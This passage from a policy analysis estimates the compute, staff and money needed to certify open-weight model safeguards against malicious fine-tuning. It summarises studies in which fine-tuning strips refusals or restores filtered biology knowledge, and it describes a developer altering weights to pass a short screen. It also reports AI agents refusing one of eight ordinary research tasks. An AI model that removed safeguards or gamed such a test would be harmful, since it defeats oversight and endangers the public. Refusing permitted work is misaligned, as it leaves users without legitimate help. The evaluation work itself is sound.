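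| Training software | The system behind its own reasoning models | Public tools, unless the developer lends its own |
| The model | A nearly finished version, before release | The same, if the developer shares it early |
| Training settings | Advice from its own researchers | A longer hyperparameter sweep |
| Training data | Private biology and browsing data | Public data, plus whatever it can build or buy |
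| Comparison models | Closed models without their refusals | Public versions, with prompts that get round refusals |
| Tests | Private biology questions and simulated networks | New tests, or access under a contract |
| Pass mark | Unpublished internal thresholds | A published threshold of its own |

Early access costs a developer little money but matters a great deal, because a certifier who has to wait for the public release can no longer prevent it. The training software and private data are probably the most expensive to replace, and weaker substitutes would weaken the attack. A developer could solve much of this by letting the certifier run attacks on the developer's systems, but then the certifier would depend on the company it was checking.

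### Has another developer done the same?

No other developer is known to have published a comparable campaign along with its costs. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It has not published the cost of that work.

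Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American company assessed Inkling, an open-weight model it had recently released. The abstract commits the company to robust safety testing and staged releases but does not discuss fine-tuning attacks or their cost.

Z.AI did at least give a timetable. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But that time was for strengthening the safeguards as well as testing them, so it is a poor guide to how long a full attack campaign would take.

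## How many GPU hours does a campaign need?

Few teams report how many GPU hours their attacks use, but anyone can estimate them from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the number of times the evaluators repeat the attack. One run usually takes few GPU hours, but repeating it can multiply the total by several hundred.

### The cost of one run

Dividing the roughly 6 × N × D operations of full fine-tuning (N active parameters, D training tokens) by what a chip gets through in an hour gives the time:

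GPU hours per run = (6 × N × D) ÷ (3,600 × F × u).

F is the chip's top speed in operations per second. The utilisation, u, is the share of that speed the training software achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and waiting for one another.

An attack that fine-tunes a model with 32 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens needs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100's top speed for this sort of work is 989 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the run takes about 54 GPU hours. Eight H100s would finish it in under seven hours. A run with low-rank adapters needs up to a third fewer operations, because the software doesn't calculate changes to the original weights.

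A campaign repeats the run many times:

campaign hours = (hours per run × attacks × settings × seeds × risk domains) + generation + tests.

Risk domains are subjects such as biology and hacking, each of which needs its own training data. Generation covers the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. To use the formula, evaluators have to decide how long each run should be and how many to do, and two research teams have made opposite choices.

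### Deep Ignorance: a few long runs

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers on topics related to biological threats. Each attack went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The team ran four attacks, two with full fine-tuning and two with low-rank adapters. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they reviewed lasted 3,000 steps with one example per step, compared with 16 per step in these attacks.

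The team also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on the standard set of hazardous biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, when random guessing would give 25%. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They added a second format in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others.

Under these attacks, filtering had its tenfold advantage over defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text instead left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but the best of the added defences quickly stopped working. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a document that contained the answer.

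The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which have the same top speed as H100s but more memory. If each run took that long, as seems likely, it used 34 GPU hours and utilisation was about 10%. If all four runs together took 17 hours, utilisation was about 40%. By the same formula, utilisation in the team's original training runs was about 40%, but those runs used a large cluster and software built for the job. The 30% in the worked example may therefore be optimistic for an evaluator using ordinary tools. At 10%, its 54-hour run would take about 160 hours.

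O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers suspect that a shortage of good training data will limit attackers more than a shortage of computing power. If so, evaluators can't make an attack much stronger just by running it for longer.

### TamperBench: thousands of short runs

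Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, against nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful material and two on harmless text. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

The study ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, or 6,720 in all. Search software picked the settings for each trial, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, based on earlier results. The search excluded the ninth attack because a single run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

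They scored each modified model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They discarded any trial that cut the model's general knowledge score by more than 10%, and took the highest harm score among the rest. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and even the most resistant reached a harm score above 0.74. In smaller searches of 30 trials, a 32-billion-weight model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight model reached 0.93, so larger models were not obviously safer.

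One of the nine attacks was the most effective against 14 of the 21 models, but its average score was 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning on harmful examples. An evaluator who wanted to know only whether refusals survive could have reached the same verdict with two or three of these attacks.

Hossain and colleagues do not report their GPU hours, but their settings imply an upper limit. Each run had at most 1,024 steps of 16 passages, with up to 2,048 tokens per passage, or about 34 million tokens in total. Training a model with 8 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 1.5 GPU hours at 30% utilisation, so all 320 fine-tuning trials would take less than 500 GPU hours. The true figure is probably much lower, since most passages would have been shorter than the maximum.

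### 52,000 hours or 1,800

A certifier who wanted the long runs of Deep Ignorance and the wide search of TamperBench would need far more computing than either team used. Eight fine-tuning attacks, each with 40 settings and three seeds per setting, make 960 runs. At 54 GPU hours per run, the 32-billion-parameter example would take about 52,000 GPU hours. A ninth attack would raise the total to about 58,000, and covering a second risk domain would double it.

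The certifier would use nearly a thousand times as much computing as the attacker described in the certificate, who has only enough for one run.

The 960 runs would process 288 billion tokens, less than 2% of the tokens used to train a 15-trillion-token model. The share is much larger for a small model. The same sweep on a Deep Ignorance model would take about 11,000 GPU hours at 30% utilisation, compared with about 15,600 to train the model.

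Screening greatly reduces the GPU hours needed. The evaluators could first run all 320 configurations at 1% of full length, or 3 million tokens each. Each run would take about half a GPU hour, and the whole screen about 170. They could then run the ten most promising configurations at full length with three seeds each, which would take another 1,620 GPU hours. The total is about 1,800 GPU hours, or 3.5% of the full sweep.

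### What the cheaper design could miss

Screening probably loses little when the safeguard is refusal training, because fine-tuning breaks refusals quickly. It is riskier when the safeguard is the model's lack of harmful knowledge, because the best attack may be slow to show results.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give an idea of how much the necessary attack length can vary. They filtered medical text out of the training data, then went a step further. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to push the model towards predicting medical text badly. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical research papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With about a billion weights, the results were:

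| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

A screen of 3 million tokens would only just have caught the last of these. But suppression lasted longer in larger models. In a model about a ninth of the size, it lasted 0.39 million tokens. If that trend continues up to 32 billion parameters, the screen could end before any attack starts to work, and the ten "best" configurations would then be chosen more or less at random.

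Here, 0.10 million tokens undid filtering, whereas the filtering in Deep Ignorance withstood 305 million. The models and subjects differ, but the definition of success probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting the next word of a medical paper partly by picking up style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi found a similar difference between the two measures in their own experiment. They continued the attack well past the point where the suppressed model had caught up at predicting medical papers, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. The token budget is therefore the least certain number in the estimate, and a certifier can't choose it without first deciding what the attacker is trying to recover.

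Evaluators also can't simply scale the budget with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover filtered medical knowledge.

Weak attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. It cut one model's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they had tuned this way. Evaluators who used only the weak attack might have passed the model.

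A dishonest developer could exploit a short screen by making a model with no safeguard look safer than one that has a safeguard. Rosati and colleagues also used the same method, altering the weights without changing the answers, to make a model harder to attack. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, which has no safeguard, normally took about 125 updates to reach 60% on the hazardous training questions. After the change it took 225, more than the 150 that the filtered model needed. On questions held back from training, its final score fell from 60.0% to 42.7%, slightly below the filtered model's 45.3%.

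The attack was brief, and a wide search over learning rates might undo some of the disguise. In a simpler experiment by the same team, the right learning rate cancelled the disguise exactly. Evaluators could also screen several altered versions of the weights. Screening three would add about 350 GPU hours to the 1,800, which seems reasonable.

The choice of screening test matters too. Hossain and colleagues found that changes in a model's willingness to answer harmful requests were largely independent of changes in its general ability, so a screen for refusals may miss the attack that produces the most capable model. Scores on their general knowledge test tended to fall along with scores in maths, coding and following instructions, but were a poor guide to scores on a test of practical biology research skills. The screen for a biology certificate therefore needs some biology questions, even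 though they cost more to write.

With little extra compute, evaluators can reserve eight of the ten places in the final round for the best setting of each attack, so that a slow attack isn't eliminated before it has had a full run. They can also pick a few rejected configurations at random and run them at full length. If any of these beats the finalists, the screen has failed and the evaluators need to widen it. Each check with three seeds would take about 160 GPU hours.

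### Generating attempts and testing the results

The estimates so far cover training on existing text. Reinforcement learning also has to generate its own training material. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. But a model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip tends to sit idle while weights load from memory. A plausible working figure for utilisation is 5%.

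Suppose evaluators give the 32-billion-parameter model 5,000 practice tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 800 million tokens. Generating them would take about 290 GPU hours and training on them about 140. Ten rounds of this would take roughly 4,300 GPU hours, more than twice as much as the screened campaign. Hacking tasks often need long attempts, which use more GPU hours. A certifier could hardly afford to repeat this under hundreds of settings, so it would depend heavily on the developer's advice about which settings work.

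Testing also takes GPU time. OpenAI's hacking evaluation of gpt-oss involved over 1,600 attempts per model. If each attempt produced 50,000 tokens, testing one modified version of the 32-billion-parameter model this way would take about 29 GPU hours, more than half as long as a full attack run. Testing all 320 screened versions would take over 9,000 GPU hours, five times as many as the rest of the campaign. Testing only the 30 versions from the final round would take about 860.

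Hossain and colleagues kept their tests short for this reason, using 560 questions from a much larger general knowledge test. A certifier would probably do the same during screening and save the long tests for the finalists.

### What the hours cost

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 per GPU hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rental company Massed Compute listed nearly the same price as the index that month, $2.73. A large or regular customer might pay close to $2.74, while a small evaluator who needs chips at short notice should probably budget for $3.53.

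At those prices, the training runs in the worked example would cost:

| Design | Runs | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 1 full | 54 | $150 to $190 |
| Screened campaign | 320 short, 30 full | 1,800 | $4,900 to $6,300 |
| Full sweep | 960 full | 52,000 | $142,000 to $183,000 |

A million dollars, the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI imagined for its attacker, buys about 365,000 H100 hours at the lower price and 283,000 at the higher one. That is enough for five to seven full sweeps, or roughly 150 to 200 screened campaigns. Computing therefore need not be a major obstacle to certifying a model of this size, if the certifier is willing to screen.

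But prices can move quickly. H100 prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The same report lists much higher prices for newer Nvidia chips, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. Those are "implied" prices, which may not be comparable with the October figures. A certifier who quotes a fixed fee months in advance takes on some of the risk that prices will change.

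### Why a trillion weights cost more than the formula suggests

Attacking Moonshot's Kimi K2 takes more GPU hours than the formula predicts. The formula gives the same figure as for an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, because Kimi K2 uses only about that many of its trillion weights for each token. But the chips have to hold all trillion in memory.

Full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for the change that training computes for it, and 12 for the running totals and high-precision copy that keep training stable. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the evaluators would need 200 of them, plus additional memory for the training text.

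Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed to about two bytes per weight, or two terabytes in total. That would fit on 25 H100s, but evaluators would probably need 32 in practice because H100s usually come eight to a machine. A heavily compressed copy of the model could fit on a single machine, but compression changes the model slightly, so evaluators would have to check their best attacks on the original.

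Renting 200 chips does not in itself increase the number of GPU hours, because the run finishes sooner. An attack that takes 54 GPU hours would finish in about 16 minutes on 200 H100s. But GPU hours also accumulate while the evaluators load the model, fix a crash or work out why the software has stalled. One hour of that work on 200 chips uses 200 GPU hours, nearly four times as much as the attack. With an unfamiliar model, the evaluators may need days of such work before their first successful run.

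Utilisation also falls because the chips must constantly exchange results, and each waits for the slowest. Different tokens use different parts of the model, so in a small training run many chips have little to do at any moment. Developers avoid this by processing millions of tokens at once, but an attacker with a small dataset can't.

If utilisation fell from 30% to 5%, GPU hours and costs would both rise sixfold. One run would take about 320 GPU hours. A screened campaign would take about 10,700 and cost $29,000 to $38,000, while a full sweep would take about 310,000 and cost $850,000 to $1.1 million. The 5% is an assumption, but not an extreme one if O'Brien and colleagues did get only 10% utilisation with two chips and a small model.

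Chips with more memory help because fewer of them have to exchange results. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100, but at the November price it costs about four times as much per hour. Any saving would therefore have to come from better utilisation and less setup time.

### What hosted fine-tuning services change

Some companies fine-tune models on their own machines using data and settings sent by the customer, and usually charge by the token. Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Inkling, sells one such service, Tinker. These services usually train low-rank adapters, so many customers can share one copy of a large model in memory. Customers avoid paying for idle chips and days of setup.

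In the worked example, at $2.74 per GPU-hour, training a model with 32 billion active parameters costs an evaluator about $0.50 per million tokens at 30% utilisation and about $3 at 5%. An evaluator who can reach only 5% utilisation on a trillion-weight model would therefore save money by using a training service that charges less than about $3, even before counting engineers' time.

A certifier could not run a whole campaign this way. The service often doesn't allow full fine-tuning or direct edits to the weights, including the alterations that Rosati and colleagues used. It also has to offer the model being tested, which rules out most unreleased models unless the developer makes a special arrangement. It may screen customers' data and reject harmful examples, so the certifier would need an exemption. Some biology datasets are too sensitive to send to another company.

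Hosted services also affect which attackers a certifier should consider. An attacker who uses one doesn't need 32 H100s or the skill to run them, only a credit card and a dataset that gets past the provider's checks. Those checks offer limited protection. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have built training data that looks harmless to such filters but still removes a model's safeguards. If a certificate covers only skilled individuals, a certifier might reasonably leave out full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model. It should still include adapter attacks, because those individuals can buy the computing by the token.

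## How many specialists and weeks does it take, and what is the total bill?

The computing for a screened campaign against a model with 32 billion active parameters costs about $5,000 to $6,300. That would pay one good machine-learning engineer for little more than a week. A credible campaign needs several people for much longer, so staff time usually makes up most of the bill.

### Who does the work

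In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They point out that designing a test takes knowledge of both the hazard and the model, and that running it can take a lot of engineering. A malicious fine-tuning test therefore needs people from several professions.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning engineers run the attacks. Many people can train a low-rank adapter on one machine, but far fewer can keep reinforcement learning stable on a model spread across 200 processors. Most of those who can probably work for AI developers.

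Biosecurity and cybersecurity experts decide what a dangerous ability looks like and whether the model has it. The UK's AISI contracts out much of this work. According to *AISI ChemBio*, a contract notice from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, AISI's chemistry and biology suppliers write questions and grading rubrics, take the tests themselves to set a human baseline, and grade the models' answers. To test hacking, AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has paid for private capture-the-flag challenges and a longer simulation of an entire attack.

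Dataset builders collect and clean the material that the attackers train on. They need advice from the same sort of experts who wrote the tests, but preferably from different individuals, because test answers may otherwise leak into the training data and make the attack look stronger than it is.

Test engineers build the software that runs each modified model through thousands of questions or hacking tasks. They also look for flaws that distort the scores, such as biology questions that a model could get right by picking the longest option.

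Security staff protect the unreleased weights, the hazardous training data and the harmful models the campaign produces. Brundage and colleagues note that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish. AISI relies on outsiders for this work too. In June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short-term contract to avoid a break in the institute's specialist security support.

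Somebody also has to define the attacker, coordinate everyone and sign the report. Few organisations have all these skills in-house, so Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common for now, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has already bought its tests this way, choosing a group of six organisations to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The nonprofit FAR.AI supplies the attackers, SecureBio the biologists and SaferAI the risk modelling (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Three subcontractors add threat modelling, wider weapons expertise and evaluation engineering.

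### How many such people are there?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Many of these people do work that doesn't call for fine-tuning attacks and have never run one.

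Government contracts give a rough idea of how supply has changed. In March 2024 DSIT hired Turing Innovations to attack AI models with the help of human experts. It held no competition because no other company could supply the service, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. By July 2025 there was at least a market, with 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, bidding to become AISI's research partner on hacking and autonomous AI (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The notice does not show how many of them could have done the job well.

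Biology specialists still seem scarce. SecureBio (2026) won its part of the EU work after an earlier contract with CAISI in the US for the same kind of tests, and it had also tested gpt-oss for OpenAI. If one nonprofit is the first choice of two governments and a leading developer, a fourth customer may have to wait.

The small number of biologists and reinforcement-learning engineers, whom every campaign needs at once, is a likelier bottleneck than the total number of evaluators. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families of open-weight models over 16 months, or about 28 a year. A standard campaign in one risk domain takes perhaps 24 to 48 person-weeks, on the assumptions set out below. Running one for each of the 28 families would occupy 15 to 30 people full-time, about the size of METR. Worst-case campaigns for all 28 would occupy roughly 95 to 190 people, a large share of the present workforce,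 but few of those families are close enough to the frontier to need one.

Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, has warned that EU governments are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the income.

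Evaluators also have little time with the model. Brundage and colleagues report that test windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days, whereas certification in aviation, nuclear safety and even some ordinary consumer products takes months. METR's reviewers of gpt-oss could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days. The standard campaign would take about eight to 12 weeks, because the team has to write the tests, run them and then have the results reviewed. But the evaluators can prepare their data, questions and software before the weights arrive, so they would need the model for only four or five of those weeks. That is still at the long end of what developers now allow.

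### Can AI agents replace the engineers?

AI agents could relieve the shortage if they can run the attacks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks in areas such as fine-tuning language models and hardening them against adversarial prompts. Each human or AI participant could use up to 40 H100 hours within 120 hours. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them.

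The main measure was how much computing a model needed to match the best human on a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that human, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The difference in cost matters more to a certifier, because GPU hours are already cheap. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, and most of the latter was the expert's pay at $119 an hour.

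These results probably carry over well to the cheaper parts of a campaign. Stripping refusals from a small model is a similar task, because it fits on one machine and the evaluator can score each attempt within minutes. A worst-case campaign is less like the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn tested, which ran on a single H100 and came with a fast, reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. There is no ready-made score for how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so biologists have to construct one, and the agents can only optimise against that score.

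The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest humans first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This would be a serious fault in certification, where ruling out an attack that works one time in five takes 14 runs. Evaluators can largely correct it by setting the number of repeats in advance.

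Choosing which attacks to try may be harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. But the test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and a proposal they dislike could still produce a successful attack.

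In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component absent from the published literature. The human submissions contained no new components either. A certifier who relies on agents can therefore expect a thorough search through known attacks, which is most of what a standard campaign involves, but can't count on the agents to find a new one.

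AI agents may also refuse the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, even though all eight were ordinary AI research. A campaign that deliberately makes models more harmful would probably meet more refusals, so a certifier would need a special arrangement with the agent's developer. An attacker could avoid the problem by using an open-weight agent with its refusals removed.

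Attackers would get the same savings. If an agent can do for a few hundred dollars what used to take an expert two weeks, someone with little training can attempt attacks that once needed a skilled developer. A certificate that assumes an attacker has, say, 100 expert hours would have to specify which AI tools those hours include. It would also become outdated quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' efficiency with computing has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, and this slower rate may be more relevant to an attacker with cheap computing.

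### What a week of expert time costs

At the $119 hourly rate in *TasteVal*, a 40-hour week costs about $4,800. Stein and colleagues give a salary of $122,000 a year for a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry, about half that rate. Neither figure includes managers, insurance, office space or the weeks between campaigns when staff have no paying customer. A certifier would therefore probably have to charge $5,000 to $10,000 per person per week, though engineers who can run reinforcement learning at large scale may cost more.

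We can check this against prices AISI has paid. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's procurement site, lists 12 weeks of work on hacking evaluations and safeguards for £293,151. The Turing Innovations contract cost £160,750 and lasted about 15 weeks (Contracts Finder, 2024). Faculty charged £298,630 for four and a half months of work on threats to AI safeguards (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024). DSIT (2026) paid £348,959 for six months of research on how to monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure.

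| Work | Price | Length | Price per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking evaluations and safeguards | £293,151 | 12 weeks | £24,400 |
| Attacks with human experts | £160,750 | 15 weeks | £11,000 |
| Threats to safeguards | £298,630 | 20 weeks | £14,900 |
| Risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | 26 weeks | £13,400 |

At $1.30 to the pound, these contracts cost roughly $14,000 to $32,000 a week, which would pay for a team of one to six people at the assumed rates. The notices don't give team sizes, so they can't confirm the rates, but they suggest the rates are roughly right.

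A methodology review is much cheaper than a campaign. DSIT received offers of about £64,000 ($83,000) for an outside review of AISI's risk assessment methods. A developer that had already attacked its model thoroughly could probably get a similar review for about the same price.

### Three budgets

The *automated screen* covers a model with 32 billion active parameters and at most a trillion in total. One engineer runs 320 short attacks with public tools and scores the results on public questions. The screen can show cheaply that a safeguard fails, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe.

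The *standard campaign* attacks the same model in one risk domain, such as biology. It combines the screened design with full-length runs of the best attacks, new expert-written questions and a human baseline. At the upper end, it includes one round of reinforcement learning experiments.

The *worst-case campaign* simulates a well-resourced attacker targeting a frontier model with a trillion weights, in both biology and hacking. It includes specialist training data and three reinforcement-learning attempts in each domain. At the upper end, the evaluators run the full sweep of 960 attacks in each domain instead of screening.

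The staff estimates below are rough judgements, in person-weeks, based on the stages of a campaign and on what is public about OpenAI's.

| Role | Automated screen | Standard campaign | Worst-case campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead evaluator and report | 0.5 to 1 | 3 to 6 | 12 to 24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning engineers | 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 | 48 to 96 |
| Biology or hacking experts | 0 | 6 to 12 | 32 to 64 |
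| Dataset builders | 0 | 4 to 8 | 24 to 48 |
| Test engineers | 0 | 4 to 8 | 24 to 48 |
| Security staff | 0 | 1 to 2 | 12 to 24 |
| Total | 1.5 to 3 | 24 to 48 | 152 to 304 |

The next table shows what this work costs at $5,000 to $10,000 per person-week and $2.74 to $3.53 per H100 hour. The screen uses 500 to 1,000 GPU hours, mostly for tests. The standard campaign uses 3,000 to 7,300, and the worst case uses 100,000 to 700,000.

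| Item | Automated screen | Standard campaign | Worst-case campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $7,500 to $30,000 | $120,000 to $480,000 | $760,000 to $3.0 million |
| Computing | $1,400 to $3,500 | $8,000 to $26,000 | $270,000 to $2.5 million |
| Paid test-takers and bought data | None | $12,000 to $48,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Outside review | None | $20,000 to $83,000 | $83,000 to $166,000 |
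| Extra secure facilities | None | None | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$9,000 to $34,000** | **$160,000 to $640,000** | **$1.3 million to $6.4 million** |
| Time from start to finish | 1 to 2 weeks | 8 to 12 weeks | 15 to 24 weeks |

The standard campaign uses 10 to 20 experts as test-takers, each working 10 to 20 hours at $119 an hour. The upper figure for outside review is the price of the AISI review, and the worst case allows for up to two such reviews. The figures for bought data and secure facilities are the least certain because no comparable prices are public.

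None of the budgets includes an uplift study, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. Such a study would give better evidence of real danger than any set of questions, but it needs many participants and, in biology, perhaps a laboratory.

The budgets also assume that the certifier already owns working test software, which a new organisation would have to build. The EU set aside €1.08 million for software to test AI agents in its tender for AI safety assistance (SamuelK, 2025, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*). Spread over 20 campaigns, that would add about $60,000 to the cost of each.

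The same tender advertised a budget of €1.8 million for CBRN risks, though the final contract price may differ. Over the consortium's three-year term, that is €600,000 a year, or about $690,000 at $1.15 to the euro. If the consortium did nothing else, this would pay for one standard campaign a year at the top of the cost range, or four at the bottom. But the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice also covers risk-modelling workshops, private evaluation tools, regular briefings, and attacks and uplift studies on demand. So either the EU expects much lighter testing than a standard campaign, or it will need more money.

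### Which assumption matters most?

In the middle of its range, the standard campaign takes 36 person-weeks at $7,500 each and costs about $370,000 in all. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the standard campaign | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| 24 or 48 person-weeks | $90,000 less or more |
| $5,000 or $10,000 per person-week | $90,000 less or more |
| Full sweep instead of screening | About $160,000 more |
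| Lowest or highest GPU price | About $2,000 less or more |

The number of person-weeks and the price per person-week affect the total bill equally, and together they account for most of its range. The price of a GPU hour has little effect unless the evaluators give up screening.

In the worst-case campaign, the choice between screening and a full sweep affects the total bill most. At a mid-range GPU price, this choice accounts for most of a $1.9 million difference in computing costs, while the low and high estimates of staff costs differ by $1.1 million. A certifier that wants to cut the cost of testing frontier models should therefore first find out how often screening misses the best attack.

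AI agents would save less than you might expect from the *TasteVal* prices. If they took over four-fifths of the work of the engineers and test engineers in a standard campaign, they would remove eight to 16 person-weeks and cut the total by about a quarter, to between $120,000 and $480,000. The biologists, dataset builders, security staff and outside reviewers would still need to be paid. For the automated screen, where engineers do two-thirds of the work, the same change would cut the bill by about half, to between $5,000 and $18,000.

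### Delay and retesting

Waiting for a certificate also costs a developer income. If a company expected to earn $500,000 a week from a hosted version of its model, an eight-week delay would postpone $4 million of income, over six times the highest price of a standard campaign. The company would earn some of that later but lose the rest to competitors. A model can lose much of its appeal in eight weeks if rivals release theirs in the meantime, as two did during OpenAI's campaign against gpt-oss.

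The evaluators lose money if the developer delivers the weights late. A standard campaign occupies the equivalent of three or four full-time people, who cost $15,000 to $40,000 a week even while they wait. A contract would need to specify who pays for the waiting time.

Testing a nearly finished version of the model, as OpenAI did, shortens the delay. But the developer might then train the model further, which could add new abilities or weaken a safeguard, and the certificate would not describe the released weights. The evaluators would have to repeat at least the ten best attacks with three seeds each and test the results again. With the data and software ready, that would take about 2,500 GPU hours and perhaps three to six person-weeks, and cost $22,000 to $69,000. A developer can avoid most of this extra work by freezing the weights before the main attacks start.

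New attacks will also appear after release. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic assessments with reviews after major events, and the publication of a much stronger attack would be such an event for an open-weight model. Adding one attack to a finished campaign means getting it to work, trying it briefly with 40 settings, running the best of these at full length with three seeds and testing the results. This would take three to six person-weeks and less than $1,000 of computing, for a total cost of $16,000 to $61,000.

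Two such retests a year for two years would add about 40% to the price of a standard campaign. A certifier with many certified models could retest each one for less, because its engineers would need to get each new attack working only once. If a model fails, the certifier can withdraw the certificate but not the released weights. The result would still help companies decide whether to build on the model and developers decide whether to reuse the safeguard.

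### How this compares with an established security certificate

The US Department of Defense requires many of its contractors to hold a Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. At the level that covers most sensitive but unclassified information, assessors check a company against 110 published requirements, and the certificate lasts three years. When the department finalised the scheme in October 2024, it estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. These estimates include the company's preparation and its yearly confirmations that it still complies, but not the security measures themselves.

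A standard fine-tuning campaign would cost roughly one and a half to six times as much as a defence assessment, and a worst-case campaign 11 to 60 times as much. Defence assessors have a much easier job because they work from a fixed list and mostly read documents, interview staff and check settings. They don't have to invent ways of breaking in, or keep trying until they are confident that nobody else could. A published standard for AI safeguards would save evaluators some of the weeks they now spend defining attackers, writing questions and arguing about pass marks. It would save less on the attacks themselves, because a fixed list of attacks would tell developers exactly what to train their safeguards against.

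## Should the developer pay the certifier?

A standard campaign against one model costs roughly $160,000 to $640,000, and the developer is the obvious party to bill. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should pay because they create the risks and profit from the products. They also cite the economist Steven Shavell, who pointed out that people who do something risky know more about its dangers than outsiders do, but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing them. A compulsory fee takes that spending decision away from developers.

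The argument fits open-weight models well because the developer gains users, reputation and perhaps paying customers, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on people who had no say in the release.

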